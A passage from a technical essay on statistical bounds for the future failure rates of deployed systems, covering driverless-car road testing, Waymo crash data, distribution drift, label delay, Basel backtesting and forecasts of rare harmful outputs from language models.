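Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to driverless cars. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that a car is at least a hundred times safer than the target $p$ of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The worst prior puts 90% of the probability at exactly $\epsilon = p/100$, the highest rate that the stated belief allows, and the other 10% just above the target, where an unsafe car is hardest to detect. With $\theta$ for the prior confidence, the probability that the car meets the target after $n$ miles without a death is then at least

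$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

This reaches 95% at 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical figure. A car with a death rate just above the target would cover that distance without a death 47% of the time, and a car with a rate of $p/100$ would do so 99% of the time. Covering the distance without a death therefore raises the odds that the car is safe enough from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1.

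Most of the reduction in required miles comes from the prior. The assessor was already 90% confident that the car met the target, and 69 million miles of driving raised that to 95%. With a prior confidence of 50%, the same formula requires 273 million miles, nearly the same number as the classical calculation. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), an earlier paper on the same approach, acknowledges that the other evidence would have to support very strong prior beliefs. It suggests pairing the machine-learning system with simpler safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Bishop and colleagues doubt that this is enough for cars on public roads, where dangerous situations can be hard to detect and harder to resolve. They also point out that a safety monitor's effectiveness depends on the vehicle it monitors, so it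 can't be established separately with less effort.

### Enlarging a deployment step by step

Bishop and colleagues ask how likely the system is to complete a stated amount of future operation without a failure, rather than what its failure rate is. Someone deciding whether to permit another year of operation needs this probability, and it is easier to bound than the rate.

In the simplest version, the assessor supplies only $P$, the prior probability that the system can never fail in the relevant way. Otherwise it has a flaw that causes a failure with some unknown probability $q$ at each decision. After $n$ decisions without a failure, the probability of surviving another $rn$ is at least

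$$\min_{0 \le x \le 1} \frac{P + (1-P)\,x^{1+r}}{P + (1-P)\,x}.$$

Here $x = (1-q)^n$ is the chance that a flawed system would have made the first $n$ decisions without failure. The denominator is the probability of the failure-free record so far, and the numerator is the probability of that record followed by $rn$ more decisions without failure. The worst case is an intermediate value of $x$, because a flaw with $x$ close to 0 would almost certainly have caused a failure already, and a flaw with $x$ close to 1 is so rare that it will probably not cause one soon.

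With $P = 90\%$ and $r = 1$, the worst case is a flaw with a 49% chance of having stayed hidden, and the guarantee is 97.4%. For ten times as much future operation, the guarantee is 92.7%. Bishop and colleagues give 94% for five times as much, which the formula reproduces. As the horizon grows, the guarantee falls towards 90%, the assessor's initial confidence. The guarantee also depends heavily on $P$. With $P = 50\%$, it is 83% for $n$ more decisions and 60% for $10n$.

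A cautious operator can use this to expand operation in steps. The operator decides how much risk of a failure to accept, works out how much further operation that allows, and repeats the calculation as failure-free experience accumulates. Bishop and colleagues call the permitted amount the confidence horizon. In their main example, it is five times past operation, at 95% confidence with a prior of about 92%.

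The horizon is a number of decisions, or of vehicle-months, and a growing fleet uses it up faster. For a fleet of constant size, one year without a failure supports confidence for the next five. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of time. Writing $t$ for the time since production began, $h$ for the horizon in calendar time and $k$ for the ratio of permitted to past operation,

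$$(t+h)^2 = (k+1)\,t^2, \qquad h = \left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t.$$

With $k = 5$, one year without failures now supports predictions for only about 1.45 more years. If total operation doubles every year, the horizon stays at about 2.6 years, no matter how long the record without failures is.

Expanding a fleet suddenly shortens the horizon more than expanding it gradually. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a pilot fleet of five vehicles runs for two years without a failure, which supports a horizon of another ten years at that size. If production then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to about ten months. If the operator instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. In both cases, the horizon recovers as long as no failure occurs.

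The weak point is the claim that the system might never fail. This claim is ruled out for the example model's ordinary errors, since it has made 20. It might be defensible for one kind of severe error if a simple rule outside the model, such as a fixed cap on the size of an insurance payment, prevents that error. Bishop and colleagues find the claim plausible for vehicles doing limited tasks in a mine or factory, but not for cars sold to the public. They also urge caution about any such belief, because the early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

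An assessor can instead claim that the failure probability is probably below some small number $s$. This works for short horizons, but the worst-case calculation then has to assume that the true probability is $s$. If $s$ is one in a thousand, the predicted failure probability can't fall below one in a thousand, even after a billion decisions without a failure. With the original version, a single failure disproves the claim that the system never fails and leaves no confidence at all. Bishop and colleagues accept this for early operation, when a serious accident would be a strong alarm signal anyway. They say the method is not suited to later stages, when even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have accidents.

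### When the system or its use changes

All these calculations assume that every decision, past and future, has the same probability of failure. According to Bishop and colleagues, this is certain only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes. For example, driving in summer is a poor guide to driving in winter, and a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where a fleet will operate. Bishop and colleagues treat independence as a tolerable approximation when failures are rare. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative method to cases where independence may not hold.

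Software updates are the most common change. If a team can show that an update did not make the system less safe, it can count the old version's record towards the new one, and any error will overstate the risk. Usually the team can't be sure that the update was safe. Littlewood and colleagues (2020) studied how much an assessor can claim when a system is replaced by one that is only thought to be better. If the team is 90% sure that an update added no fault, then in the worst case no record of the old version, however long, can make the team more than 90% confident in the new version until it has its own record.

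*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows the same effect in a worked example of a move to a new setting. The prior confidence is 80%. Adverse scenarios are rarer in the new setting (9% instead of 14%), which supports a 90% belief that the new setting is no more dangerous than the old one. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to only about 89.9%, and more such evidence adds almost nothing.

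A change in the mix of cases can also raise the upper bound. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) derived a conservative confidence bound for systems whose mix of cases in operation differs from the mix in testing. The example model's log contains 9,800 routine and 200 hard cases, with no severe errors. As long as hard cases remain 2% of traffic, the upper bound on the severe-error rate is 0.03%. But the log is compatible with a severe-error rate of 1.5% on hard cases and zero on routine ones. The bound therefore doubles to 0.06% if hard cases rise to 4% of traffic, and reaches 1.5% if every case is hard.

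### Pooling 271 million driverless miles

In 2016 no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and 275 million looked unattainable. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has published safety data up to June 2026 covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

These miles do not complete Kalra and Paddock's test, because people have died in crashes involving the cars. *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports three fatal crashes, none of them apparently Waymo's fault, and at least two happened before the end of June 2026. Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the average US death rate. Counting only crashes that Waymo caused might reduce the count to zero and the bound to 1.1, but the human rate would then also have to exclude crashes that the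 driver did not cause. Waymo considers the mileage too small to test fatalities separately.

The evidence is much stronger for less severe outcomes. The published rates imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The exact method for observed errors puts the rate below 0.03 per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers.

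All of these bounds treat the 271.3 million miles as the record of a single system, but Waymo pools the miles from every release of its software and hardware. It says that splitting the data would reduce its statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the programme's past effect on road safety, which is Waymo's stated purpose for the data, but a forecast requires the rate of the current release. If ten releases had each driven a tenth of the miles without a death, the zero-failure bound for each would be about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human average.

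The old record doesn't automatically apply after an update intended as an improvement either. Waymo released a software update in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. US regulators are investigating whether it worked, and according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy.

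Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury also varies by city, from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, with an overall rate of 0.67. If all its future driving were like its driving in Los Angeles, the overall rate would rise by 28% without any change in the cars. The comparison with human drivers varies by city and type of crash as well. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered about 50 million miles and all police-reportable crashes. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own data on injury crashes, the improvement over human drivers is smallest in Los Angeles and largest in San Francisco.

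The pooled data omit some conditions, since they come from cities without appreciable snowfall. Waymo (2026) announced in October that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would soon carry passengers in several cities, including Las Vegas, which is not among the five areas in the data. The published rates also exclude freeways. In November 2026 Waymo recalled cars because they could enter closed freeway lanes and keep driving. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, and *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reports that it came after California's Department of Motor Vehicles had banned Waymo from the state's freeways. No amount of driving on surface streets could have bounded the rate of these closed-lane incidents, in which Waymo reported no collisions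 or injuries.

### Forecasting rare behaviours of language models

A language model may answer far more queries after release than its developer could test, so a harmful answer that never appeared in testing can still appear in use. But the model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so its developer, unlike a car maker, can often estimate how likely a query is to produce a harmful answer, even when that answer is too rare to appear in a sample.

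*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test query elicits a given behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. It then forecasts risk for larger numbers of queries from how the largest of these probabilities grows as queries are added. Suppose the largest probability is 1 in 10 million among 100 queries, 1 in a million among 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, the query most likely to elicit the behaviour among 10 million will do so about 1% of the time. The paper reports that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the evaluation.

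The method relies on extreme-value theory, which describes the shapes that the distribution of a maximum can take in large samples. Without an assumption about shape, the team has only the zero-failure bound. If none of 10,000 test queries has an elicitation probability above some threshold, up to 0.03% of all queries could still exceed it, or 3,000 of the next 10 million.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) writes the target as a formula. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of queries whose risk is at most $\tau$, the probability that at least one of $n$ new queries exceeds $\tau$ is

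$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

The paper tested this on 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, using 30% of the resulting 7,725 for evaluation and treating the other 70% as deployment. Estimates from the evaluation set successfully modelled the risk in the deployment set. This is an easier test than a real release, since both sets came from one collection and the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the evaluation set.

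Jones and colleagues study changes in the number of queries but not in their distribution, which they note may shift as adversaries adapt their queries to the model or users apply it in new settings. They leave it to later work to test whether the evaluation set captures the tail and to attach uncertainty estimates to the forecasts. Searching directly for queries that trigger the behaviour avoids extrapolation, but they point out that a search can find cases too rare ever to occur in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

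Some changes in traffic do little damage to such a forecast. If the riskiest kind of query becomes twice as common, the largest probability rises about as much as it would if the total number of queries doubled, which in the example above means that it doubles. But the forecast contains no information about kinds of query that were absent from the evaluation, and their probabilities may follow an entirely different pattern.

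## How a change in the data invalidates the bound

All the bounds so far describe the process that produced the log. To apply one to next year, the team also needs to know how much next year's risk can differ from last year's, which it cannot determine just by collecting a longer log.

### Sampling error and drift

Write $\bar L$ for the observed error rate, $R_{\text{past}}$ for the running risk over the whole log and $R_{\text{future}}$ for the future risk. The difference between what the team observed and what it wants to know then has two parts:

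$$R_{\text{future}} = \bar L + \underbrace{(R_{\text{past}} - \bar L)}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{future}} - R_{\text{past}})}_{\text{drift}}.$$

Sampling error is the luck of which cases arrived and which of them the model got wrong. The methods of the earlier sections limit it to a margin $m$, which is 0.09 percentage points for 20 errors in 10,000 and shrinks as the log grows. Writing $D$ for the drift, we have, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

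$$R_{\text{future}} \le \bar L + m + D.$$

A team that reads 0.29% as a limit on future errors is assuming that $D$ is zero. If the risk rises, the bound holds only if the margin, which was not designed to cover such a change, happens to be at least as large as the rise.

*Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) splits the error in estimating the current risk in the same way, into sampling error and drift. The drift term is the largest gap between the current risk and the risk in any past period that the team includes in its average. Including older periods reduces the sampling error but can increase the drift term, so the best amount of history to use depends on how the risk has been moving. The log contains some evidence of that movement but no observations of the coming period, so the $D$ in the inequality above has to come from somewhere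 other than the log.

When only the mix of two groups changes, the drift has an exact formula, which Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, states for an environment that alternates between calm and crisis. With $q$ for the share of hard cases,

$$D = (q_{\text{future}} - q_{\text{past}})\,(R_{\text{hard}} - R_{\text{routine}}).$$

Suppose the model's error rate is 5 percentage points higher on hard cases than on the rest. If hard cases go from 2% to 4% of traffic, the risk rises by 2% of 5 points, or 0.1 points, from 0.2% to 0.3%. The change in the share of hard cases depends on the traffic, while the gap in error rates depends on the model.

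Poudel, an independent researcher, tested whether past data can supply the first factor. The test used 25 years of prices for ten stock indices and models that predicted whether an index would rise or fall the next day. Calm and crisis days were easy to tell apart. A penalty that used the share of crisis days in the later period had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the actual change in risk, partly because that share enters both quantities. When Poudel estimated the penalty from the earlier period alone, the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

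A team that can't divide its cases into groups can still limit how much drift could change the risk. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, and the expected value of a loss between 0 and 1 can't differ between them by more than this distance. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes a similar relation for conformal prediction, where the chance that a prediction set misses the right answer can rise with the same distance. But the limit is very loose. Doubling the hard cases moves the distribution by 2 percentage points, so the limit allows the risk to rise by 2 points, which is twenty times the actual rise.

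### More old data, worse coverage

Suppose the share of hard cases doubles the day after the log ends, raising the risk to 0.3%. The team's 95% Clopper–Pearson bound will cover the new risk only if the bound is at least 0.3%.

With 1,000 past decisions, the bound falls short of 0.3% only if the log contains no errors, which happens 14% of the time, so the actual coverage is 86%. With 10,000 decisions, the bound reaches 0.3% only if the log contains at least 21 errors, and the chance of that is 44%. With 100,000 decisions, the log must contain at least 272 errors, although the expected number is 200, and the chance of that is less than one in a million.

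| Past decisions | Expected errors | Bound at that count | Coverage if risk stays at 0.2% | Coverage if risk rises to 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.63% | 100% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.29% | 96% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 0.22% | 95% | Practically zero |

The smallest log gives the best coverage because its bound is so loose that it usually stays above the risk even after a rise of 0.1 points. At about 8,500 decisions, the typical bound equals the new risk. Beyond that, each additional decision from before the change tightens the bound and makes it more likely to fall below the new risk.

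After the shift, the 10,000 old decisions estimate the new risk about as accurately, in mean squared error, as 2,500 decisions drawn at random from the new traffic. Even an unlimited number of old decisions would estimate it only about as accurately as 3,000 new ones.

Survey statisticians know this problem well. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls it the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." He shows that the error of any sample average is exactly

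$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma,$$

where $f$ is the share of the population in the sample, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and the quantity itself. Random sampling keeps $\rho$ close to zero. In a large survey before the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimates that $\rho$ was about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump. That was enough to make 2.3 million such responses no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

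Last year's log is also a non-random sample if we take the population to be last year's and next year's decisions together. With 10,000 decisions in each year and twice as many hard cases in the second, the correlation $\rho$ is about −0.01. Even this small correlation lowers the bound's coverage from 96% to 44%.

The big data paradox also appears in surveys whose results can be checked. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys of first-dose vaccination in India with official records. The survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37%, and the one with 2,700 had an average error of 14%. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) reports a similar limit for simulated respondents. On opinion questions, answers from GPT-4o, the best of the eight models tested, carried about as much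 information as answers from 58 people. Generating more answers reduces simulation noise but not the mismatch between the model and the public.

### What the failure looks like

The coverage figures above assume a sudden change just after the log ends, so the log contains no evidence of it. If the hard cases had instead doubled after the first 8,000 of the 10,000 decisions, only the last 2,000 would reflect the change. The running risk would be 0.22%, the current risk would be 0.3%, and the bound would reach the current risk about 61% of the time.

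*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes two forms of slower change. In a gradual drift, the old and new distributions coexist, and a growing share of cases comes from the new one. In an incremental drift, a single distribution changes continuously. Either can produce the steady climb from the first section, in which the error probability rose from 0.1% to 0.3% during the log and averages 0.4% over the next 10,000 decisions. The bound then covers the future risk only 2% of the time. The climb is also hard to detect in the log. The first half should contain about 7 errors and the second about 13, but even if the risk were constant, the second half would contain 13 or more of the 20 errors 13% of the time.

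Seasonal changes can invalidate a bound at predictable times of year. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) mentions holiday shopping and the higher heart rates that come with less active winters. Suppose hard cases make up 4% of traffic in winter and 1.3% in the rest of the year, for an average of 2%. A bound computed from the 7,500 decisions in the nine months before winter is at least as high as the winter risk of 0.3% little more than a quarter of the time. A bound from the full year is valid for the average over the next full year, but a manager who checks the error rate in January will often find that the bound is too low. Seasonal drift is the easiest kind to anticipate, because last winter's data can be used to predict the next winter.

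Concept shift can break the bound while the traffic looks the same. Suppose a new rule reverses the right answer for one type of routine claim that makes up 0.5% of traffic. The model, which used to decide these claims correctly, now gets nearly all of them wrong, and the risk rises from 0.2% to about 0.7%. No plausible log of 10,000 decisions would have given a bound that high. The model's own confidence is no help either. A popular open-source method estimates accuracy from it, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that such estimates typically overstate performance after a change of this kind, because the model is as confident as before. (Usage varies: *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some authors call any abrupt change a concept shift.)

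A model update can change who bears the risk while leaving the overall risk unchanged. Suppose an update halves the error rate on routine cases, from 0.1% to 0.05%, and raises it on hard cases from 5.1% to 7.55%. The overall risk is still 0.2%, so the bound of 0.29% keeps its full coverage, although people with hard cases now face about 50% more errors. The separate bound for hard cases, 8.3%, doesn't reveal the change because it rests on only ten errors.

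Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, warn that a pooled measure can hide a decline in performance on a rare class in this way, and compare the pooled measure with an average that weights every class equally. For the two groups here, that average rises from 2.6% to 3.8%. The hidden change also affects the forecast, because the gap between the groups' error rates has grown from 5 to 7.5 percentage points. If hard cases doubled, the risk would now rise to 0.35% instead of 0.3%.

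### When labels are late or missing

The bound can fail because of how the team learns the right answers, even when the world stays the same. Prati and de Faria give the example of fraudulent card payments, which banks confirm only after weeks. Suppose the labels for the last quarter of the log haven't arrived and the team's software counts those 2,500 decisions as correct. The expected number of recorded errors drops from 20 to 15, the typical bound from 0.29% to 0.23%, and the coverage from 96% to 73%, although the risk hasn't changed.

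The team can avoid this by leaving out the unlabelled decisions, but then its newest evidence is three months old and drift has had longer to build up. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a detector that raises an alarm when a model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, falls by more than 5%. The alarm came soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, but never came when they were delayed by one month. However, the simulation lasted only 20 steps, and the delay took up 18 of them.

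Label delay alone doesn't bias a bound on the average risk in a given window if the team draws the cases to label uniformly from that window. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) explains that a late label changes when the team sees a loss but not which losses are in the sample. The bound therefore stays valid, though it is wider until the labels arrive.

Labels that never arrive are worse. In lending and medical screening, as Prati and de Faria note, the outcome is often known only for people the model accepted. Suppose the example team learns the outcome of every routine decision but only a quarter of the hard ones. On average it will see about 12 errors in 9,850 labelled decisions, an apparent rate of 0.125%, and its 95% bound will cover the true risk of 0.2% only 46% of the time. More data of the same kind would lower this coverage too, for the reason Meng gives. Prati and de Faria fill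 such gaps with the model's own estimated probabilities. In their experiments, this recovered the true recall (the share of a class's members that the model finds) in some real settings but only partly corrected other measures. The remaining bias depends on how well those probabilities match the true frequencies, so the method adds another assumption.

### Why no record is enough

No rule can give a useful bound on future risk that holds under every possible change in the data. Suppose a rule computes an upper bound from any log, and the bound holds with at least 95% probability whatever happens later. Consider a process whose logs have the same distribution as the real ones, but in which every later decision is wrong. Its future risk is 100%, so the rule must return 100% for at least 95% of its logs. Because the real logs have the same distribution, the rule must also return 100% at least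 95% of the time for the real process. A useful bound therefore requires an assumption that links the future to the past.

Observing next year's inputs in advance is not enough to determine the model's future error rate. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that even a team that knows the past distribution of inputs and answers perfectly, and also the future distribution of inputs, cannot determine the future accuracy of an arbitrary classifier without further assumptions that fix how probable each answer is for each future input.

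In a simple example, 10% of a clinic's patients had flu last year, and 80% of patients with flu and 10% of the others had a fever. A model that diagnoses flu whenever a patient has a fever was wrong 11% of the time. This year the share of patients with a fever has risen from 17% to 31%. If flu has spread and the fever rates in both groups are unchanged (label shift), 30% of patients now have flu and the model is wrong 13% of the time. If the clinic is attracting more people with fevers, each as likely as before to have flu (covariate shift), the model is wrong 18% of the time. Last year's records and this year's temperatures are the same in both situations, so any method that relies on them will get the error rate wrong in at least one.

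Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, also call the task "fundamentally impossible without assumptions". They add that even a method with a good experimental record depends on an assumption, because its user implicitly assumes that whatever made it work will hold for the next shift. In their comparison, earlier methods were accurate on average but usually overestimated a model's accuracy, and by more when the true accuracy was lower.

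The underlying question goes back to David Hume, who asked in 1739 what justifies any inference from the observed to the unobserved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* illustrates it with bread, which has always been nourishing so far. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) connects Hume's argument to theorems showing that no learning algorithm working from data alone can be proved better than another.

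### What would support an assumption

Some assumptions about the future may still be less arbitrary than others. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* argues that a guarantee can justify using an algorithm relative to a model of the problem at hand. The model itself then needs support. Norton (2009), in *A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction*, holds that facts about a particular subject, rather than a universal rule, license inferences about it. In his view, we reduce the risk of a wrong inference by learning more of those facts.

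The example team has little reason to expect hard cases to stay near 2% if it knows only that they were 2% last year. It has more reason if it also knows what makes cases hard. For instance, the hard cases might be claims in foreign currencies, and signed contracts might fix which countries the company serves next year. The team then needs to consider what else could change the risk, including economic cycles and demographic change, which *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) lists among the causes of shift in credit, fraud and health care.

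Past changes are evidence too, but the team must count that evidence in years rather than decisions. A hundred thousand decisions made in one stable year are a single observation of how the risk changes between years. Ten years without a harmful shift are ten observations, and the zero-failure formula from the previous section then gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the chance of a harmful shift in any one year. This bound assumes that the years are independent and that the chance of a shift is the same in each. Poudel similarly concludes that the number of past transitions limits what anyone can learn about financial crises much more than the number of trading days does. The next section covers backtests, which use such evidence.

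The strongest support for a claim about future cases is often control over the system. A team can freeze the model version and the threshold, and send any hard cases beyond 4% of traffic to people. If the software can recognise hard cases, it then nearly guarantees that they make up at most 4% of the cases the model decides.

Claims about contracts and routing rules are narrow enough for a team to check one by one, and if the forecast fails, the team can find out which of them was false. It can't do that with the bare claim that next year will be like last year. A sceptic can reply that contracts and software also have to keep working, and that we believe they will because they have so far. Norton thinks his account dissolves Hume's problem, but the team doesn't need to settle whether it does.

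### Three kinds of weaker assumption

Methods that give up stationarity differ in what they assume in its place, and this determines what they can promise.

| Assumption about the change | What the team can still promise | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| It is slow | A bound on the current risk, or on the future risk for a short time ahead | Rolling windows, weights that favour recent cases |
| Its kind or size is known | A bound on the future risk while the change stays within the stated limits | Importance weighting, distributionally robust bounds |
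| None | An alarm after the risk has risen, or an average loss near a target in the long run | Sequential monitoring, rolling risk control |

Methods for slow change assume a drift rate $\Delta$, the most that the risk can move from one period to the next. Han and colleagues' drift term for an average over the last $k$ periods is then at most $(k-1)\Delta$. This limit grows with each period of history the team includes and each period it predicts ahead.

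If the team knows what kind of change to expect, or how large it can be, it can add an allowance for the worst case. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) expresses the worst-case risk as the past risk plus the largest increase that any distribution in an assumed class could cause. Suppose hard cases can't exceed 4% of traffic and the error rates on easy and hard cases stay at 0.1% and 5.1%. The overall error rate can then rise by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the bound becomes 0.39%. This higher bound restores the full coverage that the plain bound lost. In practice the allowance should be larger, because the team has only estimated the two error rates.

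Methods that assume nothing about the change cannot forecast the error rate, so they offer a different kind of guarantee. The methods of Podkopaev and Ramdas and of Timans and colleagues monitor losses as they arrive and limit the probability of a false alarm. Rolling risk control, which Timans and colleagues discuss as an alternative, keeps adjusting a threshold so that the average loss approaches a target. Its guarantee is asymptotic, so it doesn't limit the errors in any particular month. Both approaches need labels after deployment, and they respond only after the errors that reveal a change have affected someone.

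## Checking past forecasts against what happened next

A team with a long enough log can test the stationarity assumption by running a backtest. It picks an earlier date, computes the bound it would have reported then, and counts the errors the model made in the following period. Failing a backtest is strong evidence against a bound, but passing is only weak evidence for it.

### Running a backtest

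Suppose the example team has three years of records, with 10,000 decisions a year or about 833 a month. It starts at the end of month 12, with 20 errors in the log, and forecasts month 13. Then it drops the oldest month from the data, adds the newest and forecasts month 14. By the end of the third year it has 24 forecasts to compare with 24 outcomes.

Each forecast has to set an upper limit on the next month's error count, not just on the risk, because a model whose risk stayed at 0.2% would still have an observed error rate above 0.29% in 23% of months by chance. The method for future counts in the section on computing bounds gives a limit of four errors for month 13. A forecast counts as a miss if the month has more errors than its limit.

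If each forecast has a 5% chance of missing, the team should expect 1.2 misses in 24 months. The probability of four or more is

$$\sum_{j=4}^{24}\binom{24}{j}\,0.05^{\,j}\;0.95^{\,24-j} \approx 3\%.$$

A team that counts four misses therefore has good reason to stop relying on its bounds. Three or more would occur about 12% of the time even if the bounds were valid, so a count of three justifies little more than a closer look. These figures assume that misses are independent, which is only approximately right because consecutive forecasts share eleven of their twelve months of data. A year in which errors happened to be rare can make several bounds in a row too low.

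Each forecast may use only what the team knew at the time. If errors take three months to confirm, the forecast for month 13 must exclude most of the errors from months 10 to 12. If the team adds them from today's log, it is testing a forecast that nobody could have made. The team should also choose the window length and confidence level before looking at any outcomes. If it tries six windows and reports the one with the fewest misses, the 3% no longer applies.

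### The Basel traffic-light test

Banks have run backtests under official rules since the 1990s. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, lets some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Such a model produces a daily value-at-risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Under the committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors count how many times the loss exceeded the value-at-risk in the latest 250 trading days. These days are called exceptions, and a valid model produces 2.5 of them on average.

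The number of exceptions puts the bank in one of three zones. The middle zone starts at five, the lowest count that a valid model stays at or below at least 95% of the time. The red zone starts at ten, the lowest count for which that probability is at least 99.99%. The Basel Committee's current *Internal models approach* keeps these limits and sets a capital multiplier for each count. The last three columns below give the binomial probability of each zone for a valid model and for models that produce exceptions two or three times as often as they should.

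| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Valid model (1% of days) | Twice as many (2%) | Three times as many (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% | 22% |

A model that fails twice as often as it should has a 44% chance of a green result after a year of daily checks. The Basel Committee acknowledged in 1996 that no single cut-off would reliably catch bad models without also rejecting many good ones, so it created the amber zone, where the supervisor should ask the bank for more information about its model before acting. The Committee kept the test because it preferred a clear but imperfect rule to relying on judgement alone.

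For the example team's 24 monthly forecasts, the same percentages would make up to two misses green, three to six amber, and seven or more red.

Some details of the banking rules would also help a team that runs a machine-learning model. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by leaving out data. The bank must document and explain every exception. It also runs the test twice, once with its actual profits and losses and once with those it would have made if it had held its positions fixed overnight. The higher count of exceptions decides the zone. A model team could similarly backtest both the system as it ran, with all its updates, and a frozen version of the model.

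The Committee tests one-day forecasts even though the 1996 capital rules used a ten-day loss, because a large bank's holdings change too much in ten days for a fair comparison. The ten-day forecast therefore goes untested. The test also ignores the dates of the exceptions. A bank whose four exceptions all fall in a single week is in the green zone, although such a cluster suggests that its model reacts too slowly when markets change.

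### Why a clean backtest is weak evidence

A backtest on 24 months has even less power than the Basel test on 250 days. If the team's bounds hold only 90% of the time, just 21% of such backtests will have four or more misses. If the bounds hold only 80% of the time, about a quarter of backtests will still have three or fewer misses.

Even 24 months without a miss don't establish that the chance of a miss in any one month is within the intended 5%. With that record, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound of 12%. To lower the bound to 5%, the team needs 59 months without a miss, or almost five years.

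A large rise in risk can produce few misses. Suppose the example model's risk doubles to 0.4% at the end of month 12. The chance of a miss in month 13 is only about 24%, since the model will probably make four errors or fewer. The extra errors also raise later bounds as they enter the log, so the team should expect only about one miss in the year after the doubling.

The team's three years of records allow only two comparisons for year-ahead forecasts. Bounds that fail half the time would pass both one time in four. Dividing the record into weeks wouldn't fix this. The team would have more forecasts, but each would look only one week ahead, each week would contain about 0.4 errors on average, and the data would still cover the same three years.

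More importantly, the backtest covers only changes that have already happened. If no new rule has ever reversed the correct answer to a type of claim, the record can't be used to estimate how far such a rule would raise the error rate. The record may also be unrepresentatively good, because teams tend to repair or withdraw a model once its errors rise, so the version that has stayed in use for three years is one that met no serious trouble.

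### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Companies that develop language models want to forecast a model's error rate before release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Their forecast was the share of these replies that contained some kind of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they measured the same kinds of misbehaviour in its real conversations and compared the two rates.

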